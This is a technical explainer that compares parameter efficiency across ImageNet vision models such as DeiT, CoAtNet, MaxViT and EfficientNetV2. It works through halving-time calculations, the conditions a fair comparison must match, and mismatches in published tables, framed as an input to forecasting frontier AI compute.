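# Are efficiency gains in vision models keeping pace with the parameter growth of frontier AI models?

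## What is being compared, and how to measure accuracy per parameter

In image recognition, parameter efficiency is the accuracy a model reaches relative to its number of parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Since 2020, researchers have published vision models that reach a given accuracy with fewer parameters than their predecessors needed. Over the same years, the largest general-purpose AI models grew from hundreds of billions of parameters to trillions. The question is whether the efficiency gains are keeping pace with this growth, and whether the answer helps forecast how much computing AI will need.

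The two trends are measured differently. Vision researchers can track the fall in model size at a fixed accuracy, or the rise in accuracy at a fixed size. Parameter counts for the largest general models don't hold performance constant, and a model with ten times the parameters of its predecessor is usually much more capable too. To compare the trends, a forecaster needs a measure of vision efficiency that yields a rate, which the most obvious measure doesn't provide.

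### The benchmark and the models

The standard test of image classification is ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is the correct label, so one percentage point is 500 images. Many models train first on a larger collection, usually ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million public images, or one of Google's private JFT sets, JFT-300M with 300 million images and JFT-3B with about 3 billion.

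Current vision models rely on two basic operations, convolution and self-attention. Convolution slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it. The weights are the same at every position, so a pattern learned in one part of an image can be detected in any other. Self-attention scores each pair of positions for relevance, turns the scores into proportions, and replaces the features at each position with a blend of the features at all positions, mixed in those proportions.

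*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the strengths of each operation. Self-attention computes its proportions afresh for every image and spans the whole image, which gives a network more capacity when training images are plentiful. Convolution generalises better from a limited number of images. It also needs less computation on large images, because the computation for full self-attention grows with the square of the number of positions. Hybrids combine the two operations. CoAtNet uses convolution in its early stages and self-attention in its later ones, while the network in *MaxViT* (Tu, Talebi and colleagues) uses both in every block.

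The plain vision transformer, or ViT, relies on self-attention alone. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and fed the tokens to a transformer, the design behind language models. Their ViT-Base has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. ViT-Base is the worked example below because later researchers kept retraining the same network under new conditions.

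A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. This definition doesn't specify a parameter count. When regulators need a threshold, they tend to base it on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects definitions of this kind and cites the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

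Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which a routing step sends each piece of input through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. Their "number of parameters" can mean either total parameters, which are all the weights, or active parameters, which are the ones that run for any one piece of input. A hypothetical model with 10 billion shared weights and 100 expert blocks of 10 billion each, two of which run at a time, has 1,010 billion total parameters and 30 billion active ones. It needs enough memory to hold all its weights but does arithmetic with only the active ones.

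### Why parameters and computation come apart

A vision model applies the same weights at many places in an image, so the number of weights does not settle the amount of arithmetic. ViT-Base makes this easy to check by hand. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, patches of 16 by 16 pixels form a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 tokens. One extra token, which gathers information for the final label, brings the count to 197. Nearly every weight multiplies something in every token, and each multiplication comes with an addition (together, a multiply-add). So, roughly:

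operations per image ≈ parameters × tokens = 86 million × 197 ≈ 17 billion multiply-adds

Self-attention also compares the 197 tokens with one another, which involves no weights. Each layer does this with two matrix products, each taking 197 × 197 × 768 multiplications, where 768 is the length of a token. Over 12 layers, that adds about 0.7 billion multiplications. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) reports a total of 17.63 billion for the whole network.

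Enlarging the image to 384 by 384 pixels while keeping the patch size the same makes the grid 24 by 24 and the sequence 577 tokens long. Applying the weights to all 577 tokens takes about 49 billion multiply-adds. The comparisons between tokens, which grow with the square of the sequence length, rise from 0.7 billion to about 6 billion. Dai and colleagues list the total as 55.4 billion. The only new parameters are 380 more vectors marking patch positions, which at 768 numbers each add 0.3 million parameters, so the model grows by about a third of one per cent while its arithmetic more than triples.

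Changing the patch size has an even larger effect. Dehghani and colleagues report that ViT-Base uses 78.5 billion operations with 8-pixel patches and 0.93 billion with 64-pixel patches. The 64-pixel version nevertheless has more parameters (95.3 million against 86.5 million), because turning a larger patch into a token takes more weights.

Convolution behaves the same way. A three-by-three convolution uses each weight 12,544 times per image over a 112-by-112 grid and 49 times over the 7-by-7 grid late in many networks. Enlarging the image enlarges all these grids. CoAtNet-0, a hybrid with 25 million parameters, uses 4.2 billion operations at 224 pixels and 13.4 billion at 384, with no change in parameter count.

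A language model uses its active parameters about once per token of text, so the active parameter count is a fair guide to its arithmetic per token. In vision, the count is a fair guide to arithmetic per image only when the number of tokens per image is fixed. The units also differ. Vision papers usually count a multiply-add as one FLOP, whereas in estimates of training compute for large models it counts as two. A figure of 17.6 billion FLOPs in a vision table is therefore equivalent to about 35 billion in a frontier estimate.

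### Parameters, operations and speed rank models differently

Dehghani and colleagues coined the term "efficiency misnomer" for cases where researchers report one of these measures and readers take it for efficiency in general. They plotted published ImageNet results against parameters, operations and speed. EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks found by automated search, was among the best on parameters and operations. Swin, a transformer that confines self-attention to small windows, led on images processed per second.

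Dehghani and colleagues found a sharper reversal in language transformers. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of weights at every depth, so it has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as if each layer had its own. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, has many parameters but uses only a few of them at a time. The Universal Transformer looks better than the Switch Transformer when performance is plotted against parameters, and worse when it is plotted against operations. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that matching models by parameter count makes no sense for a mixture of experts, and they call parameter count the most problematic of the common efficiency measures. Within a single family of models, the measures mostly rise together. Parameter count is therefore a reasonable way to compare a small ViT with a large one, but a riskier way to compare a ViT with an EfficientNet.

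A model with far fewer parameters can be only slightly faster. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) reports the speeds of a range of models on the V100 graphics chip. Two of them, the convolutional networks EfficientNet-B4 and RegNetY-16GF, both reach 82.9% accuracy, but EfficientNet-B4 has 19 million parameters and RegNetY-16GF has 84 million. EfficientNet-B4 processes 349 images per second, only 4% more than RegNetY-16GF's 335, partly because its input images are 380 pixels wide rather than 224.

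The smaller model can also be the slower one. *Beyond MACs* (Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni, 2026) compares RepViT-M1.5, which has 14.0 million parameters, with LowFormer-B1.5, which has 33.9 million. Both reach 81.2% accuracy. On a server graphics chip, the larger network processes 2,739 images per second and the smaller 1,146. On the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, they take almost the same time. Nottebaum and colleagues attribute such gaps to memory traffic and to how much of the work a chip can do in parallel. Depthwise convolution, which handles each channel of features separately, needs few multiply-adds but leaves the chip waiting for data. In their test networks, ordinary convolutions with more than ten times as many multiply-adds often ran just as fast.

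These problems are reasons not to frame the question in terms of parameters. There are also reasons to do so: a parameter count does not depend on the chip, it determines whether a model fits in memory, and it is often the figure people quote for frontier models. But a table of parameter counts should also list operations per image and throughput (images per second on a stated chip).

### Choosing a measure

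The obvious measure is accuracy divided by parameters. *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018) calls this "accuracy density", and *A Transfer Learning Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2026) still uses it. CoAtNet-0 has 81.6% accuracy and 25 million parameters, or about 3.3 points per million parameters. CoAtNet-7, the largest of the family, has 90.88% accuracy and 2.44 billion parameters, or about 0.04 points per million. The smaller model's ratio is almost ninety times higher, though it makes twice as many mistakes.

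Accuracies worth reporting lie between about 70% and 91%, while sizes differ by factors of a hundred or more, so dividing accuracy by parameter count gives little more than the reciprocal of size. This is why SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, all very small networks, top the 2018 comparison. *NetScore* (2018) compares 60 networks on a closely related measure, "information density", and finds the smallest ahead "by a wide margin", which it attributes to their low parameter counts. At the extreme, a program with one parameter that gives every image the same label is right on 0.1% of ImageNet-1K, which equals 100,000 percentage points per million parameters.

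Accuracy at a fixed size avoids the problem. It tracks how accurate models of one size, say 86 million parameters, have become. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a plain vision transformer with modernised components. Its base model has 87 million parameters and reaches 84.2%, against 83.8% for DeiT-III, an earlier transformer of the same size trained on the same images with nearly the same procedure. This measure suits users with a fixed amount of memory, and it suits a record built from standard sizes. However, progress is then measured in percentage points per year, which cannot be compared with a growth rate in parameters.

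Parameter saving is the better measure for that comparison. It is the factor by which a newer model needs fewer parameters than an older one to reach the same accuracy under the same conditions. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) reports that a DenseNet with 20 million parameters has about the same error on ImageNet as a ResNet with more than 40 million, a saving of a little over two. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the public ResNet training code and changed only the network.

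For language models, *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a close counterpart, "capability density", as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by the number that model has. The best density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, but that pace depends heavily on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measures how many obscure facts 100 open-weight models can recall, and finds that newer models do no better than older ones of the same size. The trend is 0.0013 a month, indistinguishable from zero, where the density law would predict 0.0129. A parameter saving measured on ImageNet likewise may not carry over to other tasks.

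To turn a saving into a rate, suppose that the parameters needed for a given accuracy fall by a constant percentage each year. If an old model needs N_old parameters, and a new one published a time T later needs N_new, the time in which required parameters halve is

halving time = T × ln 2 / ln(N_old / N_new)

A fourfold saving over four years gives a halving time of two years. DeiT-B, the version of ViT-Base that Touvron and colleagues trained in December 2020, reached 81.8% accuracy with 86 million parameters. In February 2026, the small version of ViT-5 reached 82.2% with 22 million. Both models use 224-pixel images and were trained on ImageNet-1K alone, without a teacher model to imitate. The saving is a factor of 3.9 over 62 months, so the halving time is 62 × 0.693 / 1.363, or about 32 months. Training procedures also changed in those five years, so this figure reflects changes in both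 design and training.

When the saving is close to one, small errors in it change the halving time a lot. Suppose two models are released six months apart and the newer one appears to need 1.3 times fewer parameters, which gives a halving time of 16 months. If the true saving is 1.15, the halving time is 30 months, and if there is no saving, it is infinite. Pairs of models released years apart give more stable estimates.

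Halving a model's parameters is not the same as halving its compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treats gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency as separate terms, then combines them into a doubling time for effective compute.

### Why a point near 85% costs more than a point near 75%

Each further point of accuracy takes more parameters than the last. Each step below compares a smaller and a larger model from the same family, all at 224 pixels and trained only on ImageNet-1K without a teacher model. The last column is the factor by which the model must grow to gain one point.

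| Step | Top-1 accuracy | Parameters | Added parameters per point | Growth factor per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti to DeiT-S | 72.2% to 79.8% | 5M to 22M | 2M | 1.2 |
| ViT-5-S to ViT-5-B | 82.2% to 84.2% | 22M to 87M | 33M | 2.0 |
| MaxViT-S to MaxViT-L | 84.45% to 85.17% | 69M to 212M | 199M | 4.8 |
| ViT-5-B to ViT-5-L | 84.2% to 84.9% | 87M to 304M | 310M | 6.0 |

Gaining one percentage point of accuracy takes about 2 million additional parameters at around 75% accuracy and about 200 million at around 85%. *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications* (2016) already reported that the resources models required were starting to outweigh gains in accuracy on ImageNet.

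One cause is that models learn to classify the easy images first, so the remaining errors are on harder ones. Another is that some labels are wrong or debatable. DeiT-B scores 81.8% on the original labels and 86.7% on ImageNet-ReaL, which has cleaned-up labels. A third is a shortage of training images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1K alone, their 307-million-parameter ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base, and the larger models showed their full benefit only with JFT-300M. The large number of parameters needed for each added point of accuracy in the lower rows of the table therefore reflects training on only 1.28 million images, and would fall with more data.

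Accuracy rises more slowly with parameter count near the top of the range, so a gain of half a point at 85% can represent more progress than a gain of two points at 75%, and averaging point gains across the range is misleading. The flattening also makes parameter savings unreliable near the top, where accuracy at a fixed size is a safer measure. Touvron and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.8% ± 0.2 for DeiT-B. MaxViT-B, with 120 million parameters, and MaxViT-L, with 212 million, are only 0.22 points apart. If MaxViT varies as much as DeiT-B between training runs, random variation alone could look like a nearly 1.8-fold parameter saving.

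### The rules of a matched comparison

Both usable measures assume that the two models worked under the same conditions. A matched comparison holds the four most important conditions equal.

Training data has the largest effect. ViT-Large reaches 76.5% accuracy when trained on ImageNet-1K alone, 85.3% when first pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and 87.76% when first pretrained on JFT-300M. Both pretrained results use a higher resolution than the first result. They use the same resolution as each other, so the 2.5-point difference between them comes from the larger dataset.

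Input resolution affects accuracy but is easy to miss because it doesn't change the parameter count. Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT-B at 224 pixels and then fine-tuned it briefly at other resolutions. It scored 79.9% at 160 pixels, 81.8% at 224, 82.7% at 320 and 83.1% at 384. Throughput fell from 609 images per second at 160 pixels to 86 at 384. Measured by accuracy at a fixed parameter count, the model is 1.3 points more parameter-efficient at 384 pixels than at 224, but it uses three times the arithmetic.

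The remaining conditions are the use of a teacher and the length of training. In distillation, a smaller or newer model learns to imitate a trained model as well as to predict the correct labels. The teacher for DeiT-B was RegNetY-16GF, whose 84 million parameters are not included in DeiT-B's count. Researchers measure training length in epochs, or passes through the training images. DeiT-B stopped improving after about 400 epochs without a teacher but kept improving up to 1,000 with one. The table shows the same network under six sets of conditions.

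| DeiT-B trained and tested with | Parameters | Images per second | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, 300 epochs | 86M | 292 | 81.8% |
| 384 pixels, 300 epochs | 86M | 86 | 83.1% |
| Teacher, 224 pixels, 300 epochs | 87M | 291 | 83.4% |
| Teacher, 224 pixels, 1,000 epochs | 87M | 291 | 84.2% |
| Teacher, 384 pixels, 300 epochs | 87M | 86 | 84.5% |
| Teacher, 384 pixels, 1,000 epochs | 87M | 86 | 85.2% |

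Accuracy rises 3.4 points from the top row to the bottom, with essentially no change of architecture and no extra images. The model in the fourth row, trained with a teacher, reaches 84.2%, the same accuracy that ViT-5-B reached in 2026 at the same size and resolution without one. A reader who compared the two results without accounting for the teacher would wrongly conclude that five years of work on vision transformer design had brought no improvement.

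Models that match on these four conditions can still differ in the rest of their training procedure, such as the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and the artificial distortion of training images. These can't always be made the same, because an architecture may need its own procedure. Dehghani and colleagues note that EfficientNet and MobileNet work well almost exclusively with one optimiser. The practical rule is to train each model with a procedure that suits it and to record that procedure.

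It is also best to take each number from the paper that first reported it. The comparison table in *MaxViT* lists a "ViT-B/16" with 307 million parameters and 76.5% accuracy, but ViT-Base has 86 million, and the figures belong to ViT-Large. For Swin-B at 384 pixels, trained on ImageNet-1K alone, Dai and colleagues give 84.2% and Tu and colleagues give 84.5%. In that range, a 0.3-point gain takes many millions of extra parameters.

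## Reading the CoAtNet and MaxViT results

CoAtNet and MaxViT are a good first test of these rules. Both come largely from Google, they appeared ten months apart (June 2021 and April 2022), and their training procedures are almost the same, so most of the difference between their results should come from the networks. In the published tables, MaxViT uses about 2.4 times fewer parameters than CoAtNet. How far to trust that figure depends on which rows are compared and on the results a programmer outside the two teams got from rebuilding the models.

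### How CoAtNet merges convolution and attention

Convolution and self-attention both compute the new features at a position as a weighted sum of features at other positions. Dai and colleagues built CoAtNet on this similarity. They use depthwise convolution, the channel-by-channel kind. If x_j is the list of features at position j, and y_i the list of new features at position i, depthwise convolution computes

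y_i = Σ_j w(i−j) × x_j, over the positions j in a small neighbourhood of i

The weight w depends only on the offset between the two positions. Self-attention, leaving out some learned projections, computes

y_i = Σ_j A(i,j) × x_j, over all positions j

A(i,j) = exp(x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_i · x_k)

The product x_i · x_j is a content score, which is high when the features at the two positions match. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which turns the scores into proportions that add up to one.

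Dai and colleagues partly attribute convolution's advantage on small datasets to this reliance on offsets, known as translation equivariance. The plain ViT lacks this property because it labels each patch with its absolute position.

CoAtNet's attention layers get the same property from a small change to the formula. They add a learned position weight to the content score before the softmax:

A(i,j) = exp(x_i · x_j + w(i−j)) / Σ_k exp(x_i · x_k + w(i−k))

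Suppose one position's content scores for three others are 2, 1 and 1. The softmax converts these to proportions of 58%, 21% and 21%. Adding position weights of 0, +1 and −1 changes the scores to 2, 2 and 0, and the proportions to 47%, 47% and 6%. The second and third positions have the same content score but now receive different proportions because of where they are.

This "relative attention" adds few parameters, since w is now one number per offset rather than one per channel. On a 14-by-14 grid, offsets run from −13 to 13 in each direction, so each attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run in parallel) needs 27 × 27 = 729 numbers. For larger images, Dai and colleagues enlarge the table of weights by interpolation and then fine-tune the network.

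Dai and colleagues also ran an ablation, training the network with and without the position weights used in relative attention. With ImageNet-1K alone, the weights raised accuracy from 83.8% to 84.1% at 224 pixels and from 85.3% to 85.7% at 384. With pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the two versions were nearly level after pretraining (53.0% against 52.8% on ImageNet-21K), but the gap was half a point after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. They conclude that the position weights improve generalisation more than capacity.

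The 0.3-point gain from relative attention can be converted into a parameter saving. CoAtNet-1 has 42 million parameters and 83.3% accuracy, and CoAtNet-2 has 75 million and 84.1%. Interpolating between them, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, suggests that a CoAtNet with relative attention would need about 60 million parameters to reach 83.8%. The version without it needs 75 million, so relative attention reduces the parameter count by a factor of about 1.2. The gain is only slightly larger than the ±0.2 points that Touvron and colleagues gave for DeiT-B, so this factor is a rough estimate.

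### Why convolution comes first

A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so full attention over them would compare about 2.5 billion pairs. CoAtNet therefore shrinks the image before applying attention. It has five stages, S0 to S4, and each halves the width and height of the grid, to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions across. S0 is a pair of ordinary convolutions. S1 and S2 consist of MBConv blocks, which widen the features fourfold, apply a three-by-three depthwise convolution and narrow the features again. S3 and S4 use relative attention. S3 has 196 positions and therefore 38,416 pairs, compared with 9.8 million if attention were applied at S1.

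Dai and colleagues considered two other ways to reduce computation. They briefly tried forms of attention whose computation grows linearly with the number of positions, but the results weren't good. They decided against attention within local windows because it involves a lot of rearranging of values in memory, which was extremely slow on the TPU, Google's AI chip. MaxViT later used local-window attention.

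Dai and colleagues chose the order of stages by testing five designs with similar parameter counts and computation. Four had the staged layout, with attention in none, one, two or three of the last stages and convolution in the rest. The fifth cut the image into patches at the start, as ViT does, and used relative attention throughout. They trained each design for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K and for 3 epochs on JFT, without the usual data augmentation, and compared them on two measures.

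On ImageNet-1K, Dai and colleagues compared generalisation, measured by the gap between performance on training images and on test images. Layouts with more convolution generally had smaller gaps, and the ViT-like network had a much larger gap than the other four. On the much larger JFT, they compared capacity, the ability to fit a large dataset. The layouts with two and three attention stages tied for the lead, ahead of the ViT-like network, and the all-convolution network came last. So even with plentiful data, more attention helped only up to a point. The ViT-like network has the most attention, and Dai and colleagues suspect it loses too much detail when it cuts the image into patches.

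To separate the two leaders, they fine-tuned both JFT-trained networks on ImageNet-1K for 30 epochs.

| | Two convolution stages, then two attention stages | One convolution stage, then three attention stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on JFT | 34.40% | 34.36% |
| ImageNet-1K after fine-tuning, 224 pixels | 82.39% | 81.78% |
| ImageNet-1K after fine-tuning, 384 pixels | 84.23% | 84.02% |

The layout with two attention stages was 0.61 points more accurate at 224 pixels but only 0.21 points more accurate at 384, and random variation between runs could produce the smaller gap. It also uses less computation and memory, so it was the natural choice even if the two were equally accurate.

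The number of blocks in each stage also affects accuracy. CoAtNet-2 has 6 convolution blocks in S2 and 14 attention blocks in S3. When Dai and colleagues moved four blocks from S2 to S3, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.4%. Moving two blocks from S3 to S2 gave 84.0%. The 0.7-point loss is more than twice the effect of removing relative attention, so a good part of CoAtNet's efficiency comes from how its blocks are divided between stages rather than from relative attention.

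### How MaxViT attends to the whole image at linear cost

MaxViT uses the same kind of block in all four of its main stages. Each block starts with an MBConv layer, followed by attention within small windows and then attention across a sparse grid that spans the image. Both attention steps use CoAtNet's relative attention. Google's *A Multi-Axis Approach for Vision Transformer and MLP Models* (2022) presents the design as better suited to high-resolution images than ViT.

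The first main stage has a 56-by-56 grid of positions when the image is 224 pixels wide. Window attention, which Tu and colleagues call block attention, divides this grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7, and each position attends to the 49 positions in its own window. Grid attention divides the same grid into 49 cells of 8 by 8, and each position attends to the positions in the same place in every cell, such as all the top-left corners. There are also 49 of these, but they are spaced eight positions apart across the whole image.

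Each of the N positions therefore takes part in 49 comparisons in each step, which gives

comparisons = 49N + 49N = 98N, against N² for full attention

With 3,136 positions, MaxViT makes about 307,000 comparisons, 32 times fewer than the 9.8 million of full attention. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of positions, which multiplies MaxViT's comparisons by four and those of full attention by sixteen. In the last stage the grid is 7 by 7, so both of MaxViT's attention steps amount to full attention.

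MaxViT's attention scales linearly with the number of pixels, but this makes less difference to total computation than one might expect. Going from 224 to 512 pixels per side multiplies the number of pixels by 5.2. The total operations of MaxViT-S rise 5.8 times, from 11.7 to 67.6 billion, and those of CoAtNet-2 rise 6.2 times, from 15.7 to 96.7 billion. CoAtNet avoids most of the quadratic growth by using attention only on small grids, and in both networks most of the arithmetic comes from multiplying features by weights. MaxViT's sparse attention mainly allows it to attend to distant parts of the image in early stages, where full attention would require too much computation.

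Tu and colleagues tested how much that ability contributes to accuracy on MaxViT-T, the smallest model, which scores 83.62%. Their cleanest test replaces grid attention with a second round of window attention, which leaves the number of parameters and operations unchanged. Making the swap in the first stage lowered accuracy by 0.13 points, and making it in the second or third lowered it by a little over 0.2. Removing grid attention outright lowered accuracy by 0.26, 0.24 and 0.62 points in the first, second and third stages, but that also makes the network smaller.

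Removing the convolution layers lowered accuracy more, by 0.38 points in the first stage, 0.60 in the second, 0.97 in the third and 0.53 in the fourth. The third stage has five blocks and the others have two, which helps explain its larger drop. Removing the layers also reduces the number of parameters. The order of the layers matters too. Both arrangements that begin with convolution score above 83.5%, while the four that begin with attention score between 83.0% and 83.1%.

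In another test, Tu and colleagues ran window and grid attention side by side instead of one after the other. The parallel networks were about 12% larger but scored between 0.98 and 1.63 points lower. The researchers tuned them only roughly, so some of that gap may reflect training. Across the ablations, grid attention, the main novelty of MaxViT, contributes modestly to accuracy, while convolution and the order of operations contribute more.

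### The comparison at 224 pixels

CoAtNet and MaxViT are unusually well matched for comparison. Both teams trained on ImageNet-1K alone for 300 epochs at 224 pixels, without a teacher model, and with the same optimiser, batch size and image distortions. MaxViT used a higher peak learning rate, and the teams chose different rates for randomly skipping layers during training. Tu and colleagues list speeds for both families on a V100 chip.

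| Model | Parameters | Operations per image | Images per second | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-T | 31M | 5.6B | 350 | 83.62% |
| CoAtNet-1 | 42M | 8.4B | 337 | 83.3% |
| MaxViT-S | 69M | 11.7B | 243 | 84.45% |
| CoAtNet-2 | 75M | 15.7B | 248 | 84.1% |
| CoAtNet-3 | 168M | 34.7B | 163 | 84.5% |

MaxViT-S has almost the same accuracy as CoAtNet-3, with 2.4 times fewer parameters and 3.0 times fewer operations, and it runs 1.5 times faster. Cutting parameters by a factor of 2.4 in ten months corresponds to a halving time of about 8 months, a quarter of the 32-month halving time between DeiT-B and ViT-5.

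That pace depends heavily on the choice of CoAtNet-3. Between CoAtNet-2 and CoAtNet-3, parameters more than double while accuracy rises by only 0.4 points, so a small change in MaxViT-S's score changes the result a lot. By the same interpolation, a CoAtNet would need about 152 million parameters to match MaxViT-S's 84.45%, a 2.2-fold saving. If MaxViT-S had scored 84.25%, the equivalent CoAtNet would have about 101 million parameters, and the saving would be 1.5-fold.

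The saving is smaller for the smaller models. A CoAtNet would need about 53 million parameters to match the 83.62% accuracy of MaxViT-T, which has 31 million, so the saving is a factor of 1.7. Part of that comes from a design detail that has little to do with attention. MaxViT shrinks the grid between stages inside the depthwise convolution, whereas CoAtNet does so one layer earlier because that runs faster. Dai and colleagues tried both methods and found that MaxViT's slower one adds 0.4 points of accuracy to CoAtNet-0, 0.2 to CoAtNet-1 and nothing to CoAtNet-2. Crediting CoAtNet-1 with the extra 0.2 points reduces the saving to a factor of about 1.5.

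MaxViT-S is 0.35 points more accurate than CoAtNet-2, with 8% fewer parameters and a quarter fewer operations, and runs at practically the same speed. This result is less striking than a 2.4-fold saving, but it does not depend on the part of CoAtNet's curve where added size barely improves accuracy.

### Five models near 85.7%

The series is longer if models may use larger images, and it then includes two convolutional networks from early 2021 that predate CoAtNet. Brock, De and colleagues (2021) introduced NFNet in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*. NFNet does not use batch normalisation, a common step that rescales features using statistics from a whole batch of images. In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021), who later co-wrote the CoAtNet paper, used an automated search to find networks that are both small and quick to train. All five models below were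 trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

| Model | Date | Image width | Parameters | Operations per image | Images per second (V100) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F3 | February 2021 | 416 | 255M | 114.8B | 79 | 85.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | April 2021 | 480 | 121M | 53.0B | 163 | 85.7% |
| CoAtNet-2 | June 2021 | 384 | 75M | 49.8B | not listed | 85.7% |
| MaxViT-S | April 2022 | 384 | 69M | 36.1B | 83 | 85.74% |
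| MaxViT-T | April 2022 | 512 | 31M | 33.7B | 64 | 85.72% |

From the top row to the bottom, parameters fall by a factor of 8.2 in fourteen months. Taken at face value, that is a halving time of under five months. Operations fall by a factor of only 3.4, and speed also falls. MaxViT-T, the smallest model in the table, is the slowest of the four with a listed speed.

Resolution accounts for much of the gap between the 8.2-fold reduction in parameters and the 3.4-fold reduction in operations. NFNet-F3 performs about 450 operations per parameter for each image, while MaxViT-T performs almost 1,100 because it applies its weights at more positions. The last two rows isolate this effect, since they show the same design, published on the same day, at the same accuracy. Going from MaxViT-S at 384 pixels to MaxViT-T at 512 cuts parameters 2.2-fold but operations by just 7%, and it lowers speed by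 almost a quarter. That 2.2-fold saving comes from trading parameters for pixels, with no improvement in design. Without it, the parameter saving since NFNet-F3 is 3.7-fold.

The starting point also inflates the figure. Brock and colleagues designed NFNet to train quickly and did not try to keep it small. NFNet-F1 trains up to 8.7 times faster than EfficientNet-B7 at similar accuracy, but it has 133 million parameters. EfficientNet-B6, from 2019, has 43 million, and Tan and Le report 84.6% accuracy for it, against 84.7% for NFNet-F1. A series that starts with NFNet therefore starts with a model that was already large for its accuracy. If the series starts instead with EfficientNetV2-L, which uses images nearly as large as MaxViT-T's, parameters fall by a factor of 3.9 and operations by a factor of 1.6, but MaxViT-T is 2.6 times slower.

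At 384 pixels, the halving time also depends heavily on which CoAtNet model is used for comparison. MaxViT-S scores 85.74%, close to both CoAtNet-2 (85.7%) and CoAtNet-3 (85.8%). It has 1.1 times fewer parameters than CoAtNet-2, which gives a halving time of nearly seven years, and 2.4 times fewer than CoAtNet-3, which gives about eight months. When scores are this close, the sound choice is the smallest older model that reaches the target accuracy within the margin of error, which here is CoAtNet-2.

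### Fewer parameters, fewer operations, lower speed

The slow models in the series above tend to use large images, but resolution alone does not explain their speed, as two slightly less accurate models show. MaxViT-T at 384 pixels reaches 85.24% with 31 million parameters and 17.7 billion operations. EfficientNetV2-M at 480 pixels reaches 85.1% with 55 million parameters and 24.0 billion operations. MaxViT-T has fewer parameters, uses fewer operations and takes smaller images, yet it processes 121.9 images per second on a V100, against 280.7 for EfficientNetV2-M.

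Part of the reason is probably the early layers, where Tan and Le found that depthwise convolutions are slow. Replacing them with ordinary convolutions in the early stages of EfficientNet-B4 raised operations from 4.5 to 7.5 billion, but it also raised training speed on a V100 from 155 to 216 images per second and slightly improved accuracy. Replacing them in every stage increased the network from 19 to 132 million parameters and lowered accuracy to 81.7%. EfficientNetV2 therefore uses ordinary convolutions early and depthwise ones later. MaxViT uses depthwise convolutions in all four main stages, and each of its blocks also rearranges features into windows, then into grids, and back again.

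Larger images increase memory use. Hugging Face's *Model card for maxvit_tiny_tf_512.in1k* lists 36 million activations, the intermediate values a network computes, for MaxViT-T at 224 pixels and 258 million at 512. The network has 31 million weights at both sizes, so at 512 pixels it computes about eight activations per weight.

The choice of chip can favour one design over another. According to the release notes for trained models in the open library timm (*rwightman/pytorch-image-models*), CoAtNet runs particularly well on TPUs, while MaxViT is better suited to graphics chips because of its windows. This agrees with what Dai and colleagues found when they rejected window attention. MaxViT-S's 1.5-fold speed advantage over CoAtNet-3 was measured on a graphics chip and could well be smaller on a TPU.

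### Errors and mismatches in the tables

Several numbers in these papers would mislead a reader who copied them without checking, most often the scores of older models. For EfficientNet-B7, which has 66 million parameters, the CoAtNet paper lists 84.7% and the MaxViT paper lists 84.3%. MaxViT-S, which has 69 million parameters, scores 84.45% at 224 pixels, so whether it beats EfficientNet-B7 depends on which paper's figure is used.

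Differences in training may explain this. Tan and Le trained EfficientNet-B6 at two image sizes and got 84.3% with 512-pixel images and 84.6% with 380-pixel ones. Tu and colleagues list the same network at 84.0%. EfficientNet-B6 therefore has at least three reported results, and anyone recording progress should specify which one they use. The rows in the 85.7% series are safer because the figures in both later papers match the original results. Tan and Le's headline result for EfficientNetV2 is 85.7%, and Brock and colleagues report 84.7% for NFNet-F1 and 86.0% for NFNet-F5 in their own evaluation.

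Operation counts within a single table can use different units. Dai and colleagues list ResNet-RS-420, a convolutional network with 192 million parameters, at 128 billion operations, while Tan and Le list it at 64 billion. The factor of exactly two suggests that multiply-adds were counted differently in the two figures.

Besides the mislabelled ViT-Large, the MaxViT table has a "ViT-B/32" whose label is also wrong. The row lists 86 million parameters and 55.4 billion operations at 384 pixels. The "32" is the patch size, and patches that large would give 12 × 12 + 1 = 145 tokens. Multiplying 145 tokens by 86 million parameters gives about 12 billion operations, far below the listed figure. With 16-pixel patches the operation count is 55.4 billion, so the row must describe ViT-B/16.

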